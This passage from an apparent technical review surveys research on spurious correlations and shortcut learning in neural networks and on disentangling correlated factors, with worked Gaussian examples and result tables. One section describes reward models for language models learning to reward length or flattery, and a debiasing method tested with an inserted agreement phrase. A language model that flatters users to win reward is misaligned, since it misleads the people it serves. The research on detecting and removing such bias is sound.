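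This effect alone may cause few mistakes. In the four-point dataset, the attribute's weight is always smaller than the core feature's, so reversing the correlation causes none. The classifier makes mistakes only if the core feature is weaker or the attribute stronger than in training, and the tests on the duplicated data also varied the strength of the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the two skews are the only causes of a linear model's reliance on the attribute when the task meets the five premises. They do not claim this for deep networks or harder tasks.

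### Simple features come first

Digit colours and backgrounds are often simpler than shapes. The five premises leave out this difference because they assume that a flat boundary is enough for the core features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this difference on its own in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the best decision boundary needs. In a linear feature, a single threshold separates the two classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate over five regions, so the boundary needs four pieces.

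One of Shah and colleagues' datasets has a linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples, which destroys its relation to the label but preserves its distribution. They measured how well the network's scores still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The result fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the linear feature but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the slab features together. The same happened with 249 slab features. When they removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

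An image version puts a handwritten digit above a photograph, with every 0 above a car and every 1 above a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, classified these images perfectly from the digit, and shuffling the photographs barely changed their scores. Given only the photographs, one of the four reached 95.4%.

Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature less accurate than the complex ones. They added noise to the linear feature so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, and combined it with 7-slab features that were each 100% accurate. The networks scored about 95% on test data, and 50% once the linear feature was shuffled. Relying on the simple feature therefore lowered accuracy even on the training distribution. The Gaussian example cannot explain this, because there the correlation always helps in training. Varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight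 decay did not change the outcome.

The weakness of this evidence is that someone has to decide in advance what the features are. This is easy for slabs, but nobody has a count of straight pieces for the background of a photograph. Shah and colleagues hypothesize but do not show that spurious features are usually the simple ones. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism and gives a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

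*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) explains why a small two-layer network that starts with a simple feature would not add the complex one later. The inputs are strings of $d$ values, each 1 or −1. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so it is 1 when the first two values differ and −1 when they match. The third value is the spurious attribute and equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

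Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ correlates with the label on its own; only their combination is informative. The attribute $x_3$ has a correlation of $1 - 2\lambda$ with the label. Its weights therefore grow exponentially from the start, while the weights for the core combination are much smaller early in training. The network soon classifies most majority examples correctly, so their losses fall and the gradients for learning anything else shrink. If the minority is small enough, with $\lambda$ well below $1/\log d$, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn the core combination if the attribute were absent.

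With a larger minority, the attribute's growth stops once the network is about as confident as the correlation justifies. In a simplified model of one neuron, the core feature then grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is 0.40 for a minority of 10%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. The core feature eventually overtakes the attribute in this model, but a minority a hundred times smaller makes it about thirty times slower. Simulations of the full network are less tidy. With 100 inputs and a 10% minority, the core feature stayed small for the whole run. With larger minorities, some neurons picked it up after about 500 steps while others kept the attribute, so the network ended up with both. This fits the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that networks often learn core features even when their predictions depend on spurious ones.

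*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that a network learns the spurious feature faster early in training if the feature is common and strong. The proof approximates the network as nearly linear. LaBonte and Muthukumar avoid that approximation, but their result covers only one artificial task.

### Large models memorise the exceptions

A network that classifies birds by their background will get landbirds on water wrong, but large networks usually get every training example right, including these. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how this happens. They trained models of different sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds, weighting the examples so that each group counted equally in the loss.

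| Dataset | Model | Worst-group accuracy in training | Worst-group accuracy at test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Smallest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | Large networks | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | Linear model on 90 random features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Models large enough to fit every example | 100% | 57.6% at best |

As the models grew larger, average test accuracy rose but worst-group accuracy fell. The large models fitted the rare groups perfectly in training, but they did so using details of individual images that do not recur in new ones. Without the weighting, worst-group accuracy was low at every model size.

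Sagawa and colleagues argue that a model relies on a spurious feature when doing so leaves it fewer examples to memorise. In their linear model, each example has a core feature, a spurious feature and a long list of random numbers. With enough random numbers, the lists of any two examples are almost unrelated, so the model can memorise one example by its list while barely affecting its answers on the others. Each memorised example makes the weight vector longer, and training leads to the shortest weight vector that fits every example. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, where that feature points to the wrong label, while a model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise every example whose label is hidden by the noise.

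By a rough count, the size of the minority can determine which feature leaves a model with fewer examples to memorise. Suppose noise with a variance of 1 puts the core feature on the wrong side for 16% of 3,000 examples. A model that uses the core feature must then memorise about 480 examples. A model that uses the spurious feature must memorise 300 if the minority is 10% of the data, but 600 if it is 20%, so in the second case the core feature requires less memorisation. The formal proof requires a much more extreme case, with a minority of less than one in 2,000.

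If the argument is right, removing majority examples should help a large model but weighting should not, because weights do not change which solution is shortest. Sagawa and colleagues confirmed this on CelebA. They cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data, and a large network then reached 84.9% accuracy in the worst group, ten points above the best small network trained on all the data.

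In this linear model the core feature is noisy, so the spurious one adds real information. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed that noise and made the model small. They used 1,000 training examples with 300 inputs each. One input equals the label, another is a spurious attribute that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the rest are random. A linear classifier could be perfect using the first input alone, but ordinary training produced one with 100% accuracy in training and less than 40% on data where the attribute agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

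Because the attribute is ten times as large as the core feature, a weight of 0.1 on it gives the same score as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The classifier can then use the random inputs to fit the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the attribute than on the core feature if the attribute is large enough and the exceptions are few enough. This holds even with fewer inputs than examples, so the failure does not require overparameterisation. However, they assumed the factor of ten to imitate the observation that networks usually learn spurious features first.

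They blame cross-entropy, which favors large margins even when those margins differ greatly between examples. A classifier that uses a perfect core feature can give all examples the same margin, and in their linear task, any classifier with equal margins must use the core feature alone. They therefore tried losses that discourage large scores, one of which adds a multiple of the squared score to the cross-entropy. This raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA and from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds when group labels were used only to choose the settings. Without any group labels, it rose from 57.5% to 70.3% on CelebA and from 69.1% to 78.7% on Waterbirds.

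These are averages of two runs, and ordinary training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the exact gains are uncertain. They also do not show that the margin explanation is the right one, because Pezeshki and colleagues had derived the same penalty in 2021 from a different theory, in which learning one feature early leaves too little gradient to learn the others.

### The learning rate changes the outcome

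Puli and colleagues noticed that a suitable learning rate and weight decay raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA by more than 20 points. In 2025, Barsbey and colleagues systematically studied the effect of the learning rate, which is the size of the steps that gradient descent takes, on datasets where the core feature determines the label. They trained most of the networks to 100% training accuracy and tested them on data without the correlation or, for CelebA, on the worst group. Test accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable.

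| Dataset | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits with matching colours | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Digits with matching colours | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Digits with matching colours | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Two digits, the brighter one spurious | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photographs with matching digits | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
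| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

On the coloured digits, the range was wider for the large networks than for the small one, so the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found in large models may depend partly on how people train them. On the photographs with digits, more than half of the answers were still wrong at the best learning rate.

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make a network confident early, while it still follows the spurious attribute. Cross-entropy loss is very high for confident mistakes. Suppose that one example in 40 breaks the correlation, and that the network scores the answer suggested by the attribute 2 points higher than the alternative. The loss is 0.13 on each of the 39 examples it gets right and 2.13 on the exception, which makes up 30% of the total. If the gap is 8 points, the exception makes up 99.8%. The next steps then depend almost entirely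 on the exception, much as if it had a larger weight. With small steps, the network has time to memorise the exceptions before it becomes so confident.

As evidence, they found that networks in which the exceptions dominated the loss at some point in training were also the most accurate on data without the correlation. This is an association between two results of training, and does not prove that one causes the other.

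Puli and colleagues had a different explanation, that large learning rates prevent very unequal margins. If so, the average losses on examples that follow the correlation and examples that break it should be closer together at large learning rates. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite. At a small learning rate in the task with two digits, the average loss on examples that follow the correlation was 0.0095 times the loss on examples that break it. At a large learning rate, it was 0.0000074 times. For the coloured digits, the ratios were 0.0039 and 0.0034, too close to be strong evidence.

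Other settings have similar effects. On the coloured digits, ResNet-18 reached 92.2% when the learning rate was tuned, 90.3% when the batch size was tuned and 91.8% with focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network predicts poorly. It reached 94.3% with a large learning rate and a penalty on large weights. Barsbey and colleagues recommend comparing any new remedy for spurious correlations with ordinary training at a large learning rate.

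## Why making factors statistically independent fails on correlated data

A final layer can easily ignore an attribute that has its own dimensions in the representation. Researchers call a representation disentangled when it encodes each underlying attribute, or factor, separately. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a one-to-one correspondence between the dimensions of the representation and the factors that generated the data.

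Most methods for learning a representation with one part per attribute try to make the parts statistically independent. This makes sense on the standard test datasets, whose makers varied every attribute independently of the others. In real photographs the attributes are often correlated, so parts that each represent one attribute would be correlated too.

### How the methods build in independence

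Many of the methods use no labels and start from a variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called codes, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstructions. The second keeps the encoder's output $q(z \mid x)$ close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$, in which the codes are usually independent normal variables. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The β-VAE variant gives the second term more weight, and others, such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, directly penalise dependence between the codes.

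When attribute labels are available, one can reserve a subspace of the representation for each attribute, train each subspace to predict its attribute, and penalize the mutual information between subspaces. For two subspaces, the mutual information is $I(z_1; z_2) = D_{\text{KL}}(p(z_1, z_2)\,\|\,p(z_1)p(z_2))$, which is zero exactly when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent.

### What VAEs learn from correlated attributes

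*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of foot length and body height. Tall people tend to have long feet, but either could change without the other, so a disentangled representation would have a code for each, and the two codes would be correlated. A method that optimizes for independent codes would score better on its objective with one code for overall size and another for foot length relative to height.

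Träuble and colleagues prove that a disentangled VAE with independent codes cannot fit correlated data perfectly. If height and foot size are correlated, for example, it would generate tall people with small feet too often. The average log-likelihood of an image is below the best possible value by at least the mutual information between the attributes, which is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.8^2) = 0.51$ nats for two normally distributed attributes with a correlation of 0.8. If both attributes have the same variance, their sum and difference are independent, so a VAE that encodes those instead avoids this shortfall.

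The proof concerns the best possible fit. Real VAEs maximise only a lower bound on the likelihood, and the design of the encoder and decoder also affects which codes they learn. Träuble and colleagues therefore trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without any labels. They used three image collections: Shapes3D, which contains computer-drawn coloured objects in a room, dSprites, which contains flat white shapes, and MPI3D, which contains pictures of a real robot arm. In each dataset they correlated one pair of attributes by sampling images with a probability proportional to

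$$e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two attributes once both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation.

Entanglement was measured with decision trees trained to predict each attribute from the codes. An attribute was linked to a code if its prediction depended on that code by more than a threshold. The entanglement score of two attributes is the highest threshold at which they are still connected through shared codes.

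| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair, σ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Shapes3D, object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D, object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
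| MPI3D, two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and much smaller on the other two datasets. A second version of the score, based on mutual information, shows the effect more clearly on dSprites, rising from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 at σ = 0.2. On MPI3D it rises only from 0.49 to 0.54, because the VAEs had already mixed up the two movements when the movements were independent.

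In models trained on Shapes3D with a strong correlation between size and angle, one code typically changed both attributes together, along the correlation, and another changed them against it, as expected from the likelihood argument. The usual disentanglement scores did not clearly rise or fall as the correlation got stronger, partly because they average over all the attributes and only one pair was correlated.

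However, the models had retained the information. Träuble and colleagues gave one of them objects with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and it reconstructed them well. The codes of these new images continued the grid formed by the codes of the training images, although the grid was at an angle to the axes. A simple correction might therefore be enough to align the grid with the axes.

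### Two repairs

One repair uses a few labels after training. Träuble and colleagues found the two entangled codes, fitted a linear regression from them to the two attributes, and replaced the codes with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, about 0.02% of Shapes3D, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. More labels helped little, and with 10,000 the score at σ = 0.2 was still 0.15.

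Linear regression can fail for an attribute like colour, whose values have no natural order. A small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but reduced the score for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. Träuble and colleagues drew this network's labelled images from a distribution without the correlation, so the repair needs some examples that don't follow it.

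The other repair changes the training data. The VAE receives pairs of images that differ in one unlabelled attribute. It estimates which code differs most between the two images and makes the other codes equal. If the codes stood for overall size and relative foot length, changing only the feet would alter both, so this rule favours one code per attribute. It often produced perfect disentanglement, however strong the correlation was. The pairs could still follow the correlation, since a small change in one attribute was enough.

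Consecutive video frames can supply such pairs, because most of a scene stays the same from one frame to the next. But Träuble and colleagues note that it may be impossible to change a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, while keeping everything else fixed.

### Why full supervision does not help

Labeling every image does not solve the problem if training still penalizes statistical dependence between the subspaces. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two correlated attributes, and suppose each subspace determines its own attribute.

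1. There are then functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ with $s_1 = g_1(z_1)$ and $s_2 = g_2(z_2)$.
2. Applying a function to a variable cannot add information about anything else, so $I(s_1; s_2) \leq I(z_1; z_2)$.
3. The attributes are correlated, so $I(s_1; s_2) > 0$.
4. Therefore $I(z_1; z_2) > 0$, and the subspaces are not independent.

Funke and colleagues prove the same result by a longer route and conclude that at least one of two independent subspaces must lack information about its attribute. One can also calculate how much is missing. Any information that the attributes share must either be shared by the subspaces or be missing from one of them:

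$$I(s_1; s_2) \;\leq\; I(z_1; z_2) + H(s_1 \mid z_1) + H(s_2 \mid z_2)$$

Here $H(s_1 \mid z_1)$ is the uncertainty about the first attribute that remains once its subspace is known. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are men, half are smiling, and the two attributes match 90% of the time. The attributes then share 0.53 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If the subspaces are independent, the remaining uncertainties about the two attributes must add up to at least 0.53 bits, however large the network or dataset.

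### The cost in the Gaussian example

The damage is easy to calculate in the two-thermometer example, where each town's temperature has variance 1, the correlation between the two temperatures is 0.8, and the noise variance is 0.1. The model now has to estimate both temperatures from two independent numbers, one for each town.

1. The sum and the difference of the measurements are independent, with variances of 3.8 and 0.6. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives $u = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{3.8}$ and $v = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{0.6}$. This step is called whitening.
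2. Any rotation of $u$ and $v$ is also independent. The rotation that predicts the temperatures best is $z_1 = (u + v)/\sqrt{2} = 1.28x_1 - 0.55x_2$ for the first town and $z_2 = (u - v)/\sqrt{2}$ for the second.
3. The best estimate of $s_1$ from $z_1$ is $0.836z_1 = 1.07x_1 - 0.46x_2$.

By symmetry, the full matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.07 & -0.46 \\ -0.46 & 1.07 \end{pmatrix}$$

A warm reading in the second town now lowers the estimate for the first, even though warm weather in one town is evidence of warm weather in the other. If the thermometers read 1 and 0, the estimates are 1.07 and −0.46, so the model predicts a below-average temperature for the second town, whose thermometer shows the average. The penalty makes the model exaggerate the differences between the towns and understate what they have in common.

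Funke and colleagues report that this solution explains 69.8% of the variance in training and 65.0% when the correlation falls to 0. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

| Noise variance | Solution | Correlation 0.8 (training) | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Smallest squared error | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| 0.1 | Independent estimates | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% |
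| 0 | Smallest squared error | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | Independent estimates | 80.0% | 44.4% | 8.9% |

With perfect thermometers, an ordinary model would copy the readings and be right at any correlation. With the independence penalty, this case becomes the worst one in the table. The penalty was meant to stop the model from depending on the correlation, but the weights that cancel a correlation of 0.8 are wrong for any other correlation.

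Funke and colleagues replace the penalty with one that requires independence only among examples with the same value of an attribute. Other researchers still aim to separate the attributes but look for weaker assumptions about how they vary.

### Requiring only that every combination is possible

Cows on sand are rare, but they exist. Roth and colleagues therefore assume only that any value of one attribute can occur with any value of another, however rarely. The set of values that can occur is the support of a distribution. Their assumption, called factorised support, is that the support of the whole representation contains every combination of the values its separate codes can take:

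$$\mathcal{S}(z) = \mathcal{S}(z_1) \times \mathcal{S}(z_2) \times \dots \times \mathcal{S}(z_k)$$

Factorised support, the assumption that every combination of code values can occur, can distinguish the right codes from the wrong ones even when the attributes are correlated. Suppose that foot length and height each range from 0 to 1, and that every combination occurs. Their sum can be 2 and their difference can be 1, but not both at once, because the sum is 2 only when both attributes are 1, which makes the difference 0. Codes for the sum and the difference therefore violate the assumption, while codes for the attributes themselves satisfy it. The argument works only for attributes with a limited range. The temperatures in the Gaussian example have no limits, so every combination of sum and difference is possible, and factorised support cannot identify the right codes.

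To turn the assumption into a training objective, Roth and colleagues take a batch of images and, for each pair of codes, form every combination of the values in the batch. They find the combination that is furthest from any real image's codes and add up these distances over all pairs:

$$\hat{d}_H = \sum_{i<j} \;\max_{z \,\in\, Z_i \times Z_j} \;\min_{z' \in Z_{ij}} \; d(z, z')$$

$Z_i$ contains the batch's values of code $i$, and $Z_{ij}$ contains the pairs of values that actually occur together. Each term is a Hausdorff distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets are. If a batch contains the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the combination (1, 0) is missing and the nearest pair in the batch is 1 away, so the distance is 1. Adding one image with codes (1, 0) reduces the distance to 0. Giving every image the same codes would also reduce the distance to 0, so the objective includes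 a reconstruction term to prevent this.

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on Träuble's three image collections. They scored the models on uncorrelated images using DCI-D, which measures how far each code is useful for predicting only one attribute. The table lists median scores out of 100 on Shapes3D.

| Training data | β-VAE | Hausdorff objective alone | β-VAE with Hausdorff term |
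| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correlation | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| One correlated pair, σ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| Two correlated pairs, σ = 0.1 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Three correlated pairs, σ = 0.1 | 37.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| One attribute correlated with all others, σ = 0.2 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |

The added term raised the score in every row, but even with it, the score fell by almost half when the number of correlated pairs went from zero to three. Scores on the other collections were much lower. On MPI3D with three correlated pairs, the term raised the median only from 11.6 to 14.3. In a separate test on Shapes3D, Roth and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the attributes from the codes. The term improved accuracy most when the correlations changed most between training and test.

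These experiments also only partly satisfy the assumption they are meant to test. At σ = 0.1, an image with one attribute at its minimum and the other at its maximum is $e^{-50}$ times as likely as one where they match, so it never occurs in practice. Smaller mismatches do occur, which may be why the term still helped. Missing combinations might also explain part of the decline down the table. Training in batches makes the problem worse, because a combination found in 1% of the data is absent from about half of all batches of 64 images.

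If a combination of factors never occurs, the independence objective can favour the wrong representation. Suppose the data contain purple 2s, purple 4s and green 4s, but no green 2s. Correct codes for digit and colour would be statistically dependent, because one of their four combinations would never occur, so the objective would penalise them. A model could avoid the penalty by using one code to distinguish all three kinds and keeping the other constant, but this would mix digit and colour completely.

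*Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022) reports a related failure on coloured digits. Its method compares a training set that lacks some combinations of digit and colour with a second set that contains them, and tries to make the representation's support the same in both. In one failed run, the model found a valid but unintended solution to the optimisation problem by giving similar codes to purple 2s and green 4s instead of to purple 2s and green 2s.

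Roth and colleagues acknowledge that requiring every combination of all attributes may be too strong, which is partly why they compare only pairs of codes. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, independently derived factorised support from a causal definition of disentanglement. They also have to assume that the cause of the correlation never makes any combination impossible.

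Theorists have since looked for conditions under which the right codes are the only solution. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that this holds for correlated attributes under certain assumptions. Small changes in different attributes must alter the image in perpendicular directions, some smoothness conditions must hold, and, here too, every combination of attribute values must be possible. In their example, the position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by a pair of coordinates or by its distance and angle from the centre. Only the coordinates can take every combination of values, because the ball can be furthest from the centre only in the direction of a corner. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also identify attributes by how they act on the data, so changes in how often their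 values occur together do not matter.

The penalty on dependence may not be needed in practice. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a method that instead requires mixtures of codes from different images to produce valid images. On Shapes3D with one to three correlated pairs, its DCI score was about 0.80, compared with 0.84 without correlation. The score of Roth and colleagues' best method fell much further, but the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable, and the newer ones are averages of only three runs. In *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, Hu and Chen (2026) object that relaxed constraints like factorised support do not guarantee disentanglement, though they have worked in some experiments.

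### Using an observed variable that changes the spurious factors

Another assumption is that some observed variable is related to the spurious factors but not to the core ones. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this assumption to language models. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people often prefer longer answers, or answers that agree with them, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery regardless of the answer's quality.

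Ng and colleagues call the observed variable a surrogate, $S$. It could be the length of an answer or whether the answer mentions a certain concept. They define the core factors $Z_C$ as all the hidden factors that are independent of $S$, and the spurious factors $Z_S$ as the rest. The two kinds of factor may otherwise depend on each other. Their main assumption is that $S$ changes the spurious factors enough. For every set $A$ of factor values that is not defined by the core factors alone, there must be two values of the surrogate with

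$$P(Z \in A \mid S = s) \neq P(Z \in A \mid S = s')$$

A model that fits the data and whose core codes are independent of $S$ then recovers exactly the information in $Z_C$. If its core codes also depended on a spurious factor, the probability of some event involving them would change with $S$, so they would not be independent of $S$.

The assumption is hard to satisfy when $S$ takes only two values, although Ng and colleagues present two as sufficient. Suppose enthusiasm is the only spurious factor and is normally distributed with variance 1, around 0 in short answers and around 1 in long ones. Its distance from 0.5 then has the same distribution in both. A feature that encodes this distance would be independent of length even though it measures enthusiasm, so the assumption fails. In a synthetic test with two values of $S$, the learned and true core factors predicted each other with an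 average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Ng and colleagues attribute the gap to limited data and imperfect optimisation, but too little variation in $S$ could also contribute.

A second theorem covers data without a surrogate and uses differences between the people who judge the answers. If each person's judgement is a linear function of some of the factors, and the judgements vary enough, one can recover the factors that everybody uses. These are the core factors only if everybody uses all of the core factors and there is no spurious factor, such as flattery, that everybody uses.

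The text experiments use a surrogate. In one, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to 80% of the correct answers where the user had guessed correctly, and to 20% of the wrong answers where the user had guessed wrongly. In another, positive shoe reviews in the training data mention colour and negative ones mention size. They varied these correlations at test time and recorded the lowest accuracy.

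| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Earlier method with an invariance penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ng and colleagues' core codes | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

An accuracy of 0.63 is low, but in the experiment with the agreement phrase the method stayed within 0.05 of a model trained on data without the added phrase. On the shoe reviews, much of the gain seems to come from something other than separating the factors, because a reward model that used all the codes, including the spurious ones, reached 0.55. The separation had a clearer effect on a measure of how much the concepts bias the predictions, which was 0.42 with all the codes and 0.15 with only the core codes.

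The method still requires the core codes to be independent of the surrogate, and its training loss includes a penalty to enforce this. In the experiment with the agreement phrase, correct answers contain the phrase more often than wrong ones, so correctness is not independent of the surrogate. This makes correctness a spurious factor by Ng and colleagues' definition, and core codes that fully recorded it would violate the requirement. Their theorem therefore does not guarantee that the reward model keeps information about correctness, which it needs most.

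## Making parts of a representation independent given an attribute

If most of the smiling people in a set of photographs are men, a subspace for smiling and a subspace for sex will be correlated even when each records only its own attribute. Among the smiling people alone, however, a clean smile subspace carries no information about sex. Funke and colleagues therefore compare the subspaces only among examples that share the value of an attribute, and penalise the dependence that remains. The quantity they minimise is the conditional mutual information, or CMI:

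$$I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{s_1}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z_1, z_2 \mid s_1)\,\|\,p(z_1 \mid s_1)\,p(z_2 \mid s_1)\big)\Big]$$

It is zero exactly when the subspaces $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent within every value of the attribute $s_1$.

### The argument from a common cause

The case for this penalty has five steps.

1. The two attributes are correlated because they share a cause, and neither influences the other. For example, one source of photographs might supply mostly smiling men and another mostly serious women.
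2. In a good representation, each subspace depends only on its own attribute and on noise that does not affect the other subspace.
3. Any dependence between the subspaces must then run along a single chain, from $z_1$ through $s_1$, the common cause and $s_2$ to $z_2$.
4. Knowing $s_1$ breaks the chain, because nothing further along it adds information about $z_1$. Knowing $s_2$ breaks it too.
5. A good representation therefore satisfies $I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1) = 0$ and $I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_2) = 0$, so training should aim for both.

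Good representations meet the two conditions, but useless ones can too. If both subspaces are constant, for example, they are independent no matter what one conditions on. Funke and colleagues therefore add the CMI terms to the ordinary classification loss, which makes each subspace predict its own attribute.

Suppose again that half the people are men, half are smiling, and the two attributes match 90% of the time. If each subspace records only its own attribute, and does so perfectly, the subspaces share 0.53 bits of information, so an unconditional penalty would discourage this solution. Their CMI given either attribute is zero, because fixing an attribute makes its subspace constant. If the smile subspace also records sex, the CMI given smiling rises to 0.47 bits, which is the uncertainty about a person's sex once we know whether they are smiling. The CMI given sex is still zero, because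 the sex subspace is still constant among people of the same sex. In this example, conditioning on smiling detects only extra information in the smile subspace, and conditioning on sex detects only extra information in the sex subspace, so training needs both conditions.

The conditions protect against correlation shift because they make the error rates for one attribute independent of the other. If $z_2$ determines $s_2$, then $I(z_1; s_2 \mid s_1) \leq I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1) = 0$. The final layer computes its prediction $\hat{s}_1$ from $z_1$ alone, so it recognises smiles equally well in men and women. If smiling stays equally common and the images within each group stay the same in kind, the accuracy is

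$$\sum_{s_1} p(s_1)\,p(\hat{s}_1 = s_1 \mid s_1)$$

and the correlation between the attributes does not appear in it. The accuracy may still be low, since a classifier that always answers "smiling" also treats men and women alike.

### The Gaussian example completed

In the two-thermometer example, only one useful solution satisfies the conditions. The codes are $z_1 = ax_1 + bx_2$ and $z_2 = cx_1 + dx_2$, the temperatures have a correlation of 0.8, and the noise variance is 0.1.

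1. For a known temperature in the first town, $x_1$ varies only because of noise, with a variance of 0.1. The other reading, $x_2$, still varies with the part of the second temperature that the first does not predict, so its variance is 1 − 0.8² + 0.1 = 0.46.
2. These two variations are independent of each other, so the codes are independent given $s_1$ only if $0.1ac + 0.46bd = 0$. By symmetry, they are independent given $s_2$ only if $0.46ac + 0.1bd = 0$.
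3. Both equations hold only if $ac = 0$ and $bd = 0$, which means that each thermometer can contribute to only one code.
4. The squared error is smallest when each code uses its own town's thermometer, so the encoder is the identity, with $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$.

Either equation alone would allow mixed codes, such as $z_1 = x_1 + 0.1x_2$ with $z_2 = x_2 - 0.46x_1$ for the first equation.

The final layer then divides each reading by 1.1 to allow for the noise. The resulting estimate for each town uses only that town's thermometer. It explains 90.9% of the variance at every correlation, one percentage point less than least squares achieves in training. Funke and colleagues give the identity matrix for the whole estimate, which leaves out the division by 1.1 and would explain only 90.0%.

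### Training against a discriminator

There is no formula for the CMI for images, so Funke and colleagues reduce it indirectly, using a second network called a discriminator. Each round of training works as follows.

1. The encoder turns a small batch of images into representations and divides each one into subspaces, one per attribute. A linear classifier predicts each attribute from its own subspace.
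2. For one value of one attribute, such as "smiling", the program selects the images in the batch that have this value.
3. It keeps the smile subspace of each selected image and exchanges the remaining subspaces at random among the selected images. If there are several other subspaces, they move together.
4. The discriminator receives intact and shuffled representations, along with the attribute value, and learns to tell them apart.
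5. The encoder learns to classify the attributes and also to make the discriminator fail.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for every value of every attribute.

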